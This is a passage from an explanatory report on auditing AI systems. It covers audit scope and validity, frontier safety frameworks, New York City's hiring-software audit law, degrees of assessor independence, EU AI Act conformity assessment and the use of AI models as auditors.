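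The settings around a model can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to the retailer. At a cut-off of 60, 500 women and 520 men pass, a ratio of 0.96. The retailer then receives too many applications and raises the cut-off to 80. Now 80 women and 130 men pass, and the ratio falls to 0.62. This can happen if men's scores are more spread out, so more men score at the very top. The developer could still truthfully tell customers that the model had passed its audit and that nobody had altered it since.

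Components that work well separately may cause harm in combination. An engineer might test the extraction code and find that it recovers 98% of the words in a CV, while a colleague tests the model on clean text and finds that it gives sensible scores. But if the missing 2% is mostly dates, the model may treat a continuous career as one long gap, and neither engineer would have seen the problem. Conversely, a company may be able to use a model with worrying tendencies safely if it surrounds the model with strong controls.

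The last form of the error concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but store the model carelessly. An auditor who tested only the public service would miss the risk that a thief could copy the model and run it without the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two of the leading AI developers have had research-related intellectual property stolen. They conclude that auditors of such developers should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis.

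Tests of single components remain useful because a test of the whole system can reveal that women with two-column CVs receive low scores, but not whether the extraction code or the model is responsible. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar propose dividing an audit of generative AI into three parts, one for the model, one for the application built on it and one for how the provider governs access to the model. An auditor who follows this plan still has to check how the parts affect each other. Otherwise the lost dates will not appear in any of the three reports, even if each report is accurate.

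### How often auditors examine whole systems

Other industries have audited the connections between components for decades. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. An update to the control software had gone into service without adequate review, and pilots lacked training to counter its errors. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) uses the crashes to introduce the system integration audit, which examines how components, people and surroundings work together. Faults that arise at the system level also need tests at that level. Aerospace regulators require system integration audits to use independent outside auditors and follow a recognised standard.

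To find out whether anything comparable exists for AI, Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024, added documents from their own collection and screened a total of 4,259 documents. They kept the 58 that discussed auditing and covered the model's interactions as well as the model itself. They sorted these interactions into three kinds. In the hiring program, components interact when the extraction code passes text to the model. The system interacts with its surroundings when recruiters decide how much to trust the scores. Two AI systems would interact if the developer used another company's language model to summarise CVs before scoring them.

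About two-thirds of the 58 documents (65.5% in the results, "over 66%" in the discussion) put forward a concept or proposal rather than applying an existing method. Most of the audits had no independent outside auditor, and nearly three-quarters relied on an internal approach. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Less than a third concerned general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems, and in those, assessors usually studied the original model and the product built on it separately. The companies responsible for the two rarely worked together to trace a problem from one to the other.

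Some of the documents themselves made the mistake of assessing only the model rather than the full system. In one, researchers called their work an audit of AI systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but used only measures of the model, such as sensitivity (the proportion of real melanomas it identified). A patient also needs a usable photograph and a doctor who responds sensibly to the result. Davis and colleagues cite another review in which 57.3% of the measures proposed for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3% to the full system.

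These figures describe published work better than current practice. The searches ended two years ago and covered mainly academic databases, so they would have missed audits that companies keep confidential. The lack of outside auditors is also partly explained by the documents themselves, since a proposal that nobody has carried out does not need an auditor, and over half the documents did not clearly define the auditor's role. But the researchers chose documents that considered whole systems. If few of even these described a completed, independent audit against a standard, AI auditing in general is unlikely to do better.

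### Auditing a company against its own policy

When auditors assess an organisation, they often compare its conduct with its written policy, so the policy determines much of the scope. Most leading AI developers have published safety frameworks that describe how they intend to identify and control catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The last column below shows the score for a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

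| Area | Median score | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governing risk management | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8%. The scores measure what companies promised in writing, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. A company could also score well and then break its promises. xAI, for example, committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the document in which developers usually report them. The criteria come from a framework that one of the scorers helped develop, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write the policy that came third. They disclose the connection and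 publish the reasons for every score, so a reader can check whether they were too generous.

The results on unknown risks matter most for scope. Nine of the twelve companies monitored only two to four areas of risk, and none scored above 10% for committing to look for new ones. An auditor checking whether such a company follows its policy will therefore seldom have reason to carry out an exploratory assessment. The company could comply fully and still be unprepared for a danger its policy does not mention.

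The companies also gave outside reviewers different tasks. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 provided for an outside review roughly once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42 promised annual external audits of compliance with its framework. OpenAI provided for outside checks of its security controls and tests of its safeguards, but not for an audit of whether it followed its framework as a whole. All three could say they used external review, but a reviewer at OpenAI might discover that a safeguard was easy to defeat, while Anthropic's reviewer would check only whether the company had carried out the steps it promised.

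One argument for reviewing procedures is that catastrophes are too rare for an auditor to judge a company by counting them, whereas the auditor can fairly easily check whether the company ran a promised test before releasing a model. But such a review would not show whether the test was too easy.

The policies have also changed. Anthropic published version 3 of its policy in February 2026, after the scoring had closed, so its scores and the quoted limit apply to version 2.2. Stelling and colleagues found earlier revisions that weakened companies' commitments without a clear explanation. xAI, for instance, removed specific danger thresholds that had appeared in its draft. An auditor's statement that a company complied with its framework therefore means little unless the auditor specifies the version.

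*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that covers both procedures and results. The assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, collects data, code and documents, and rates each stage of the system's life on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Each topic receives one rating for how the team worked and another for the results. For the hiring program, one rating might concern whether the developer had studied how recruiters already chose candidates, and the other whether the finished program suited their work. The assessor also asks whether using AI was better than carrying on as before, which an audit of the finished software can easily leave out.

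The method has an overall grade for "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which lets an assessor report that the question remains unanswered instead of passing or failing a system on too little evidence. So far the researchers have tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, and discussed it with six experts. They describe the results as early evidence. For the two tools, they interviewed leaders, designers, developers, deployers and users, but not people in need of housing, so the trials were narrower than the method.

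### Versions and dates

A conclusion also applies to a particular version of a system over a particular period. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an advanced AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. The developer might connect the model to a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. Customers might not notice, and the product's name might stay the same.

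The choice of period can also produce a favourable result by itself. Say that the hiring program has a 40% chance of meeting the threshold in any one month, because the number of applicants is small and the ratio varies, and that the months are independent. The chance that it meets the threshold in at least one month of the year is

1 − 0.6¹² = 0.998

A retailer that can choose which month is audited after seeing the figures will almost certainly find one with good results. Even a month chosen honestly may be unrepresentative. For example, an audit of applications from March would miss the seasonal hiring before Christmas, when the retailer receives far more applications and recruiters have less time to override the program.

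Brundage and colleagues recommend basing how often something is checked on how quickly it changes. Auditors could examine slow-changing matters, such as who has authority over safety decisions, in periodic reviews, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover settings that change quickly. At the end of 2025, however, they found that outside assessments of advanced AI were still mostly one-off, and that companies often updated their systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess the risk.

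### What a scope statement should disclose

Readers can allow for these limits only if the assessor describes them. Bogen asks assessors to disclose the version they examined, their methods, their assumptions and any statistical uncertainty, and to record important harms that they noticed outside their remit. Brundage and colleagues add that findings should come with explicit conditions and lapse automatically when a key condition no longer holds. A statement for an audit of the hiring program that met both demands might look like this:

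| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Do women pass the cut-off at no less than 80% of the rate for men, in each type of job? |
| Object | Model 4.2 and extraction code 1.9, as used by the retailer with a cut-off of 60 |
| Period | All applications from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 |
| Method | Ratio and margin of error for each type of job; the auditor set the threshold before receiving the data |
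| Not examined by choice | Recruiters' decisions after the cut-off; effects on disabled applicants |
| Not examined for lack of access | The developer's training data; versions sold to other customers |
| Noticed but not investigated | Several complaints from people with career gaps |
| Valid until | 30 June 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the model, the extraction code or the cut-off, or uses the program for a new type of job |

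Different reasons for an exclusion call for different responses. If the auditor left out disabled applicants to save money, the retailer can pay for another study. If the developer refused to provide its training data, the retailer may want to ask why before it renews the contract. In an audit of the hiring company pymetrics, Wilson and colleagues examined only one of the company's products because of limits on access. Davis and colleagues report that they stressed the importance of "understanding what we were not auditing". A company that uses other firms' technology may be unable to provide the missing evidence itself. Researchers who audited AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca found that its dependence on outside suppliers of models and training data limited what they could audit.

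If the developer advertises the program as "independently audited" but puts the scope statement on page 40 of a report, few customers will learn that the auditor ignored disabled applicants. The summary should therefore give the main exclusions alongside the result. It should give the same prominence to the entry for complaints about career gaps, which may be the only sign that the auditor answered a less important question than the one applicants would have asked.

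Setting the expiry conditions takes some judgement. If every update ended the audit's validity, a program that changed weekly would almost never have a valid audit, and customers would learn to ignore the rule. If only a "major" change counted, the developer could call every change minor. The auditor can reduce the problem by naming the components that matter and setting a test for the rest, such as allowing an update if the scores of a fixed set of applications move by less than one point on average. Someone still has to report the change. The retailer knows when it raises the cut-off, but only the developer knows when it replaces the extraction code, so their contract should require each to notify the other and the auditor.

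## New York City's audits of hiring software

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool specifically for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

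If the retailer recruits in New York, it must post a summary of the latest audit on the jobs pages of its website, with the date it began using the hiring program. The summary must explain where the data came from and give the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio (explained below) for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The retailer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the program on them. The notice explains how to request a different selection process, but the retailer does not have to provide one.

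The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In its final rules of April 2023, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection limited that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

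The retailer's program is covered as long as no recruiter sees applications below the cut-off, because the score alone decides who is rejected at that stage. If the retailer drops the cut-off, shows recruiters every application, and gives the score and the recruiter's own rating equal weight, the score no longer outweighs everything else. The retailer can then conclude that the law does not apply, even if recruiters seldom disagree with the software. Two employers can therefore use the same model and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and nobody has to approve the decision.

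The required tests cover only sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. An auditor can meet the requirements without checking how the program treats older or disabled applicants, or people with career gaps. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed the public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had influenced both the definition of the tools and the omission of characteristics such as age and disability.

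### Who counts as independent

An independent auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". The rules exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either.

The rules exclude auditors with a stake in the tool, but they let the employer or vendor choose the auditor, pay the fee and control much of the evidence. In one example in the rules, an employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor data from several customers. The rules do not mention the prospect of further work from the same client.

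The rules also do not require auditors to have any training or licence. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out these audits, observe that lawmakers have paid more attention to auditors' independence than to their qualifications or the quality of their work. According to Cen and Alur, the city left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. It did not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

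### The impact ratio

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the program selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is

0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. This four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. A ratio of 0.60 may prompt an investigation but does not prove illegal discrimination, and an employer with a ratio of 0.85 can still be sued.

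Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The retailer could publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the program, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

The ratio also does not reveal whether a difference could be due to chance. The usual test divides the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error. Overall, the program selected 80 of 200 people, or 40%, so the result is

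0.20 ÷ √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 2.9

This is well above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If only ten men and ten women had applied and the program had selected five of the men and three of the women, the ratio would still be 0.60, but the test would give 0.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The city does not require auditors to do this calculation.

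For tools that score applicants, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. They work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits.

In an extreme case, 50 men score 90 and 50 score 40, while 50 women score 65 and 50 score 55. The median is 60, and half of each group is above it, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. If the retailer sets its cut-off at 80, 50 men pass and no women do.

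### Small groups and pooled data

In the city's example of a vendor that supplies data from several customers, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, the most selected group. The women's ratio is

(7 ÷ 17) ÷ (215 ÷ 412) = 0.789

If the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.902. A single decision can therefore move a small group across the four-fifths line.

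Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do. They must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves. A percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small for a reliable ratio. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 19,000, which is large enough.

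In an example with only 168 applicants, the auditor could not leave out a group of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four scored above the median, and this 75% rate tied with Hispanic men's for the highest. If the fourth had also scored above the median and no other result had changed, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75.

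Pooling data from several employers can hide a problem in the same way as combining different posts. Suppose another customer of the developer receives applications from 1,900 women and 1,900 men, and the program selects half of each. An auditor who adds the retailer's applicants to these gets

| | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
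| Other customer | 950 of 1,900 | 950 of 1,900 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 980 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 0.98 |

The retailer may rely on the pooled audit if it has contributed its own data or has never used the program.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in real data from pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games. The study analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But of the individual positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to these positions.

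The data predate enforcement of the law, and about 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the figures do not measure how New York's audits performed. But they show that a vendor could truthfully publish reassuring ratios while many applicants applied for positions with worse ones. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, and note that the city's example appears to combine them.

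Of the people who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4% from all ten, more than would happen if the decisions were independent. An audit of a single employer cannot detect this, because each employer sees only its own rejection.

### What employers published

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if looking for work, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers counted 18 audit reports, including two that employers supplied later, and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about recruitment for shops or warehouses.

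The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs were not covered. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. However, auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Wright and colleagues identified an employer that had taken down an audit with low ratios in two demographic categories. Employers have a reason to withhold low ratios, because publishing them could help someone sue, and a lawsuit could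 cost much more than the city's fines.

A larger study seems to contradict these results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. But the studies counted different things. The reports that Wright and colleagues examined contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, the chance that a report would contain at least one is

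1 − (1 − 9/386)³⁰ = 0.51

The close match is partly luck, since the samples differed and one report could contain several audits. Still, a low ratio somewhere in an audit may reflect only the number of groups tested. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race or ethnicity, sometimes in combination with sex.

Missing data make the ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. For example, a program might select 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.80, with another 50 applicants of unknown sex. If those 50 were all women and the program rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 of 150 and the ratio would be 0.53. If the program selected them, women would have a higher selection rate than men.

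Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, under this kind of worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

Some audits had more basic faults. The rules allow test data when an employer does not have enough real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports used them. In one case, the scores came from a random number generator, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats people. Over half the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed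 a tool.

### Enforcement

The department relies on complaints, but applicants who do not know that software has screened them have little reason to complain. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions under the law.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one. These figures do not show how common violations are across the city.

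The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to take steps such as making an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

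Federal policy may be moving away from enforcing legal claims based on unequal outcomes. A 2025 executive order called for scrutiny of such claims. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo of June 2026 argued that enforcing them contradicts Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination. If federal agencies stop acting on low ratios, employers may be less afraid to publish them, but may also have less reason to fix the tools.

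### What a more independent auditor could have changed

A more independent auditor would probably not have fixed most of these weaknesses, because they arise before or after the auditor's work. An employer decides whether the law applies to it before it hires an auditor. If it decides it is exempt, the auditor's independence makes no difference. An auditor also cannot make the city investigate employers that publish nothing.

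If auditors had to send their reports directly to the city, employers could not hide bad results by leaving audits unpublished, and they would have less control over the reports. But an employer that feared a bad result might not commission an audit at all, so the requirement would work only if the city checked which employers were using hiring software.

Greater independence would probably help most with the quality of the evidence. An auditor who did not depend on the vendor for work could insist on the retailer's own records and refuse to test random scores. Such an auditor could also refuse to pass a tool when most of the data were missing, but could not supply the race of applicants who had not disclosed it. The published audits do not show whether commercial pressure or incompetence caused the worst mistakes. The rules also permit pooling data, so even a government auditor might do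 so unless the rules were changed.

The narrow scope is mostly the city's choice. The law describes its tests as a minimum, so an auditor could also examine age or disability. Lam and colleagues added governance and risk assessment to their own criteria, but nearly all the audits that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed covered only the required groups. An independent auditor might want to investigate career gaps, but someone would have to pay for the extra work and give the auditor the data.

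### The case for the law

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the United States. Supporters can point out that researchers found many of these faults only because employers had to publish something. Gerchick and colleagues turned the audits into a public dataset covering 22 tool vendors that later researchers can build on.

The law also created work for a new group of auditors. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing organisations, three of which (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced over half the reports. Staff at these firms have published criticism of the city's metrics and proposed more demanding audits. Auditing has made some progress towards becoming a profession, but auditors still disagree about how to calculate the one ratio the law requires.

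Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers measure their hiring tools, discuss how they use them and consider whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Its hiring did not necessarily become fairer, because human recruiters may be more biased than the software they replace, and the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

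Public records of the audits are also easily lost. The city has no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. They recommend that future laws require employers to file every audit with the enforcing agency and keep old versions online. The agency could then find out which employers had failed to renew their audits, even if no applicant had complained.

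## What makes an assessor independent

In New York, an auditor with no financial interest in a hiring tool can still depend on the employer or vendor for the work, the fee and much of the data. Asking who controls each step that could change the result is therefore more informative than asking whether the assessor is a third party.

Bogen considers four matters important: which systems the assessor examines, which questions the assessor may ask, how much of the findings becomes public, and whether the assessor wants a lasting relationship with the organisation or others like it. Pay, editing and earlier work on the system matter too. The developer of the hiring program could use each kind of control to get a better report:

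| Question | How the developer could influence the result |
|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | It picks a consultancy known for lenient reports |
| Who sets the scope? | It asks about women and men but not about career gaps |
| Who controls the evidence? | It supplies data only from the customer with the best results |
| Who pays, and on what terms? | It holds back half the fee until it has accepted the report |
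| Who can edit the report? | It moves the worst finding to an appendix |
| Who decides on publication? | It publishes good reports and files the others away |
| Who can offer future work? | It mentions that three more products will need an audit |
| Did the assessor help build the system? | It hires the consultant who designed the scoring, who would have to criticise their own work |

Adding up the answers would not give a sensible score, because one bad answer can undo several good ones. A consultancy with complete control over its report will still mislead readers if the developer gives it unrepresentative data. Conversely, it matters less that the consultancy is paid by the developer if a regulator chooses the consultancy and receives the report directly.

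### Low, moderate and high independence

Bogen groups assessments into three degrees of independence and describes the benefit that people expect from each.

An assessment has low independence if the organisation being assessed conducts it or largely controls whoever does. Such an assessment is expected to be thorough and to start early. For example, a developer's engineers can test a hiring program before customers know about it, look inside the model to find out why it gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps, and try a repair the same day. However, they may need a manager's approval to investigate a subject or to show colleagues the results, and the company may decide that a problem they found is an acceptable risk.

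In a moderately independent assessment, a credible outsider with little stake in the result checks the organisation's claims or practices. The prospect of this check should encourage the organisation to fix problems beforehand, and a good result gives customers some confidence. A contract usually gives the assessor access to documents, interviews and unreleased products. A large company can easily afford the contract, but a small developer might have to take the money from its testing budget.

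An assessor is highly independent when nobody restricts their questions or wording. Journalists, academics and campaigners do most highly independent assessments, sometimes without the organisation's knowledge. They tend to earn the most public trust, but they can rarely examine a product before its release, when a warning would be most useful, and they may not notice when the developer changes it. It is also unclear who should pay them if the developer must not, and some experts have asked regulators to consider public funding.

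These degrees are convenient, but each combines several answers from the table. Bogen discusses New York's hiring audits under high independence, but "moderate" seems more accurate because the auditors depend so much on the employer or vendor.

### Two audits of hiring software

The audits of HireVue and pymetrics show how much two moderately independent assessments can differ. Both companies let outsiders check their claims about bias in a specific hiring assessment, using definitions and measures fixed beforehand. Readers had to accept HireVue's legal agreement to see ORCAA's report on the company, and they were left unsure how much HireVue had influenced it.

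Wilson and colleagues (2021), the academics who audited pymetrics, published their contract, audit protocol, data-sharing agreement, non-compete agreement and budget. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a research grant to their university before they delivered any results. The contract barred the company from editing the findings or limiting their distribution except to protect proprietary information, which did not include the findings themselves.

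Each of these terms removes a temptation or a suspicion. A company that has already paid cannot threaten to withhold the fee. Without a definition of proprietary information, a company might claim that an embarrassing pass rate was a trade secret. Because the contract is public, readers can check these terms themselves instead of taking the academics' word for them.

Even so, Young and colleagues (2022) criticised the audit for apparent conflicts of interest. Careful drafting of the agreement could not remove every such conflict, because pymetrics still funded the audit, and researchers in this position might hope for another grant or continued access to a company's data. The freedom to publish also did not widen the questions agreed for the audit.

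The pymetrics audit was easier to trust than HireVue's because readers could find out what pymetrics had been able to influence, though this doesn't prove that the audit was more accurate.

### A reviewer answerable to a court

Meta's settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements went further by limiting the company's control over the choice of reviewer. Meta could propose a candidate, who had to be objective, independent and expert in algorithmic fairness and could not have worked on the matter before. The government could then accept the candidate or ask the court to select someone else.

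The settlement also listed the information that Meta had to give the reviewer and allowed either side to take disputes to the court. This gave the reviewer more leverage than an ordinary consultant, who can only complain or resign if a client refuses to provide a dataset.

Meta still had some influence. It proposed a candidate first, so the government was responding to Meta's choice rather than searching for the best reviewer. The reviewer could also check only the metrics that Meta had negotiated. And because the arrangement depended on a lawsuit, the retailer cannot get a court-backed reviewer for the hiring program just because it wants one.

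### Employees, government testers and METR

An assessor's employer can be a poor indicator of independence. Many companies organise their internal controls as "three lines of defence". The people who build a product manage its risks, a compliance or risk team sets the rules and oversees the builders, and an internal audit team checks whether the other two groups are doing their jobs. All three groups work for the company, but Bogen considers the compliance and audit teams capable of moderate independence.

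An assessor's independence depends heavily on whom they report to. If the hiring software firm's head of audit answers to the sales director, a critical report could end the head of audit's career. Answering to a committee of the board instead prevents the sales director from quietly suppressing the report, but the board itself might still suppress it, and neither arrangement gives applicants access to it.

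Companies do not pay the salaries of the government testers who assess them, but may control their access. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. The parties kept the details confidential because of "commercial sensitivities". Bogen therefore rates the arrangement as moderately independent, and notes that it looked more like collaboration than oversight. A tester who needs the company's continued consent has a reason to avoid antagonising it, even with a government salary, and could be blunter if a law guaranteed access.

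Bogen's discussion of low independence includes an organisation from outside the companies, METR, which studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI. METR worked with leading developers to design and run tests of their models, but stated in 2024 that nobody should regard this work as meaningful oversight. The statement was unusually candid, since a developer could easily have presented METR's involvement as an outside audit. Helping a company with a test does not give an organisation the power to demand other tests, publish what it finds or stop a release. The statement concerned METR's early evaluations, and a different arrangement could give it more independence.

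### Who assesses high-risk AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment of high-risk systems. For most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, the developer, which the Act calls the provider, assesses its own system. People often wrongly report that an outside body must always do the assessment.

This procedure is called internal control. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the developer verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets them too. The developer also checks that the system's design and development process matches the documentation.

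The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. According to the European Commission's *Article 31*, such a body must be independent of AI developers and other interested parties. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality system. The two procedures therefore cover much of the same material and differ mainly in who judges it.

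Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended rules on which procedure applies:

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, including employment, education and essential services | The developer, by internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric uses, such as remote identification of people | The developer or a notified body if the developer has fully applied official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
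| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

Employment uses are subject to internal control, as the guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* also sets out, so the hiring software firm will assess its own program. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to such uses, but it must first consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

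Biometric developers may have less choice than the table suggests. They will have to use a notified body if neither the remaining EU standards on high-risk AI nor substitute specifications from the Commission are ready by December 2027. The EU's official standards bodies have already missed two deadlines for these standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they had published only one, on quality management.

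Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI. But they must also follow standards or specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The rules on regulated products probably explain some of the confusion, because an AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the product containing it requires outside assessment. That makes it sound as though every such product must go to a notified body.

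The same regulation set the dates in the table. A system already on the market when its rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If public authorities are meant to use the system, however, the developer and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The hiring software firm could therefore sell an unchanged program to private retailers after December 2027 without even a self-assessment.

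Even outside assessment leaves the developer some control. The European Commission's *Article 43* lets the developer choose any notified body, unless the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution. In those cases, the public authority that supervises the market acts as the notified body.

The 2026 amendments created another arrangement for systems supervised by the EU's AI Office, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If one of these systems needs outside assessment, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The developer still pays the notified body directly, and the body may want to please it, but the developer can no longer reward the body with the next assignment. Few systems are likely to need this procedure because the listed uses other than biometrics rely on internal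 control.

### When the auditor is also an AI

Assessors increasingly use AI themselves, which the list above does not cover. If the hiring program uses a language model to summarise CVs and an audit firm uses the same model to check the summaries, the firm may miss the model's errors even if it has no tie to the developer. A model that misreads a date when summarising a CV may well misread it again when checking the summary.

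*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol that grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three separate scales. The first concerns who controls the auditor. The second concerns the "substrate", meaning the model family, training, tools, safeguards and hosting on which an AI system depends. The third concerns who could have altered the evidence without detection.

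| Grade | Party in control | Substrate of the AI auditor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting as the audited system | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Different version of the model, with some shared technology | Logs controlled by the AI provider |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited one hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records, with an outside witness who can expose later changes |
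| 3 | An assessor whom someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, plus fixed rule-based checks | Records from protected hardware that proves which code ran |

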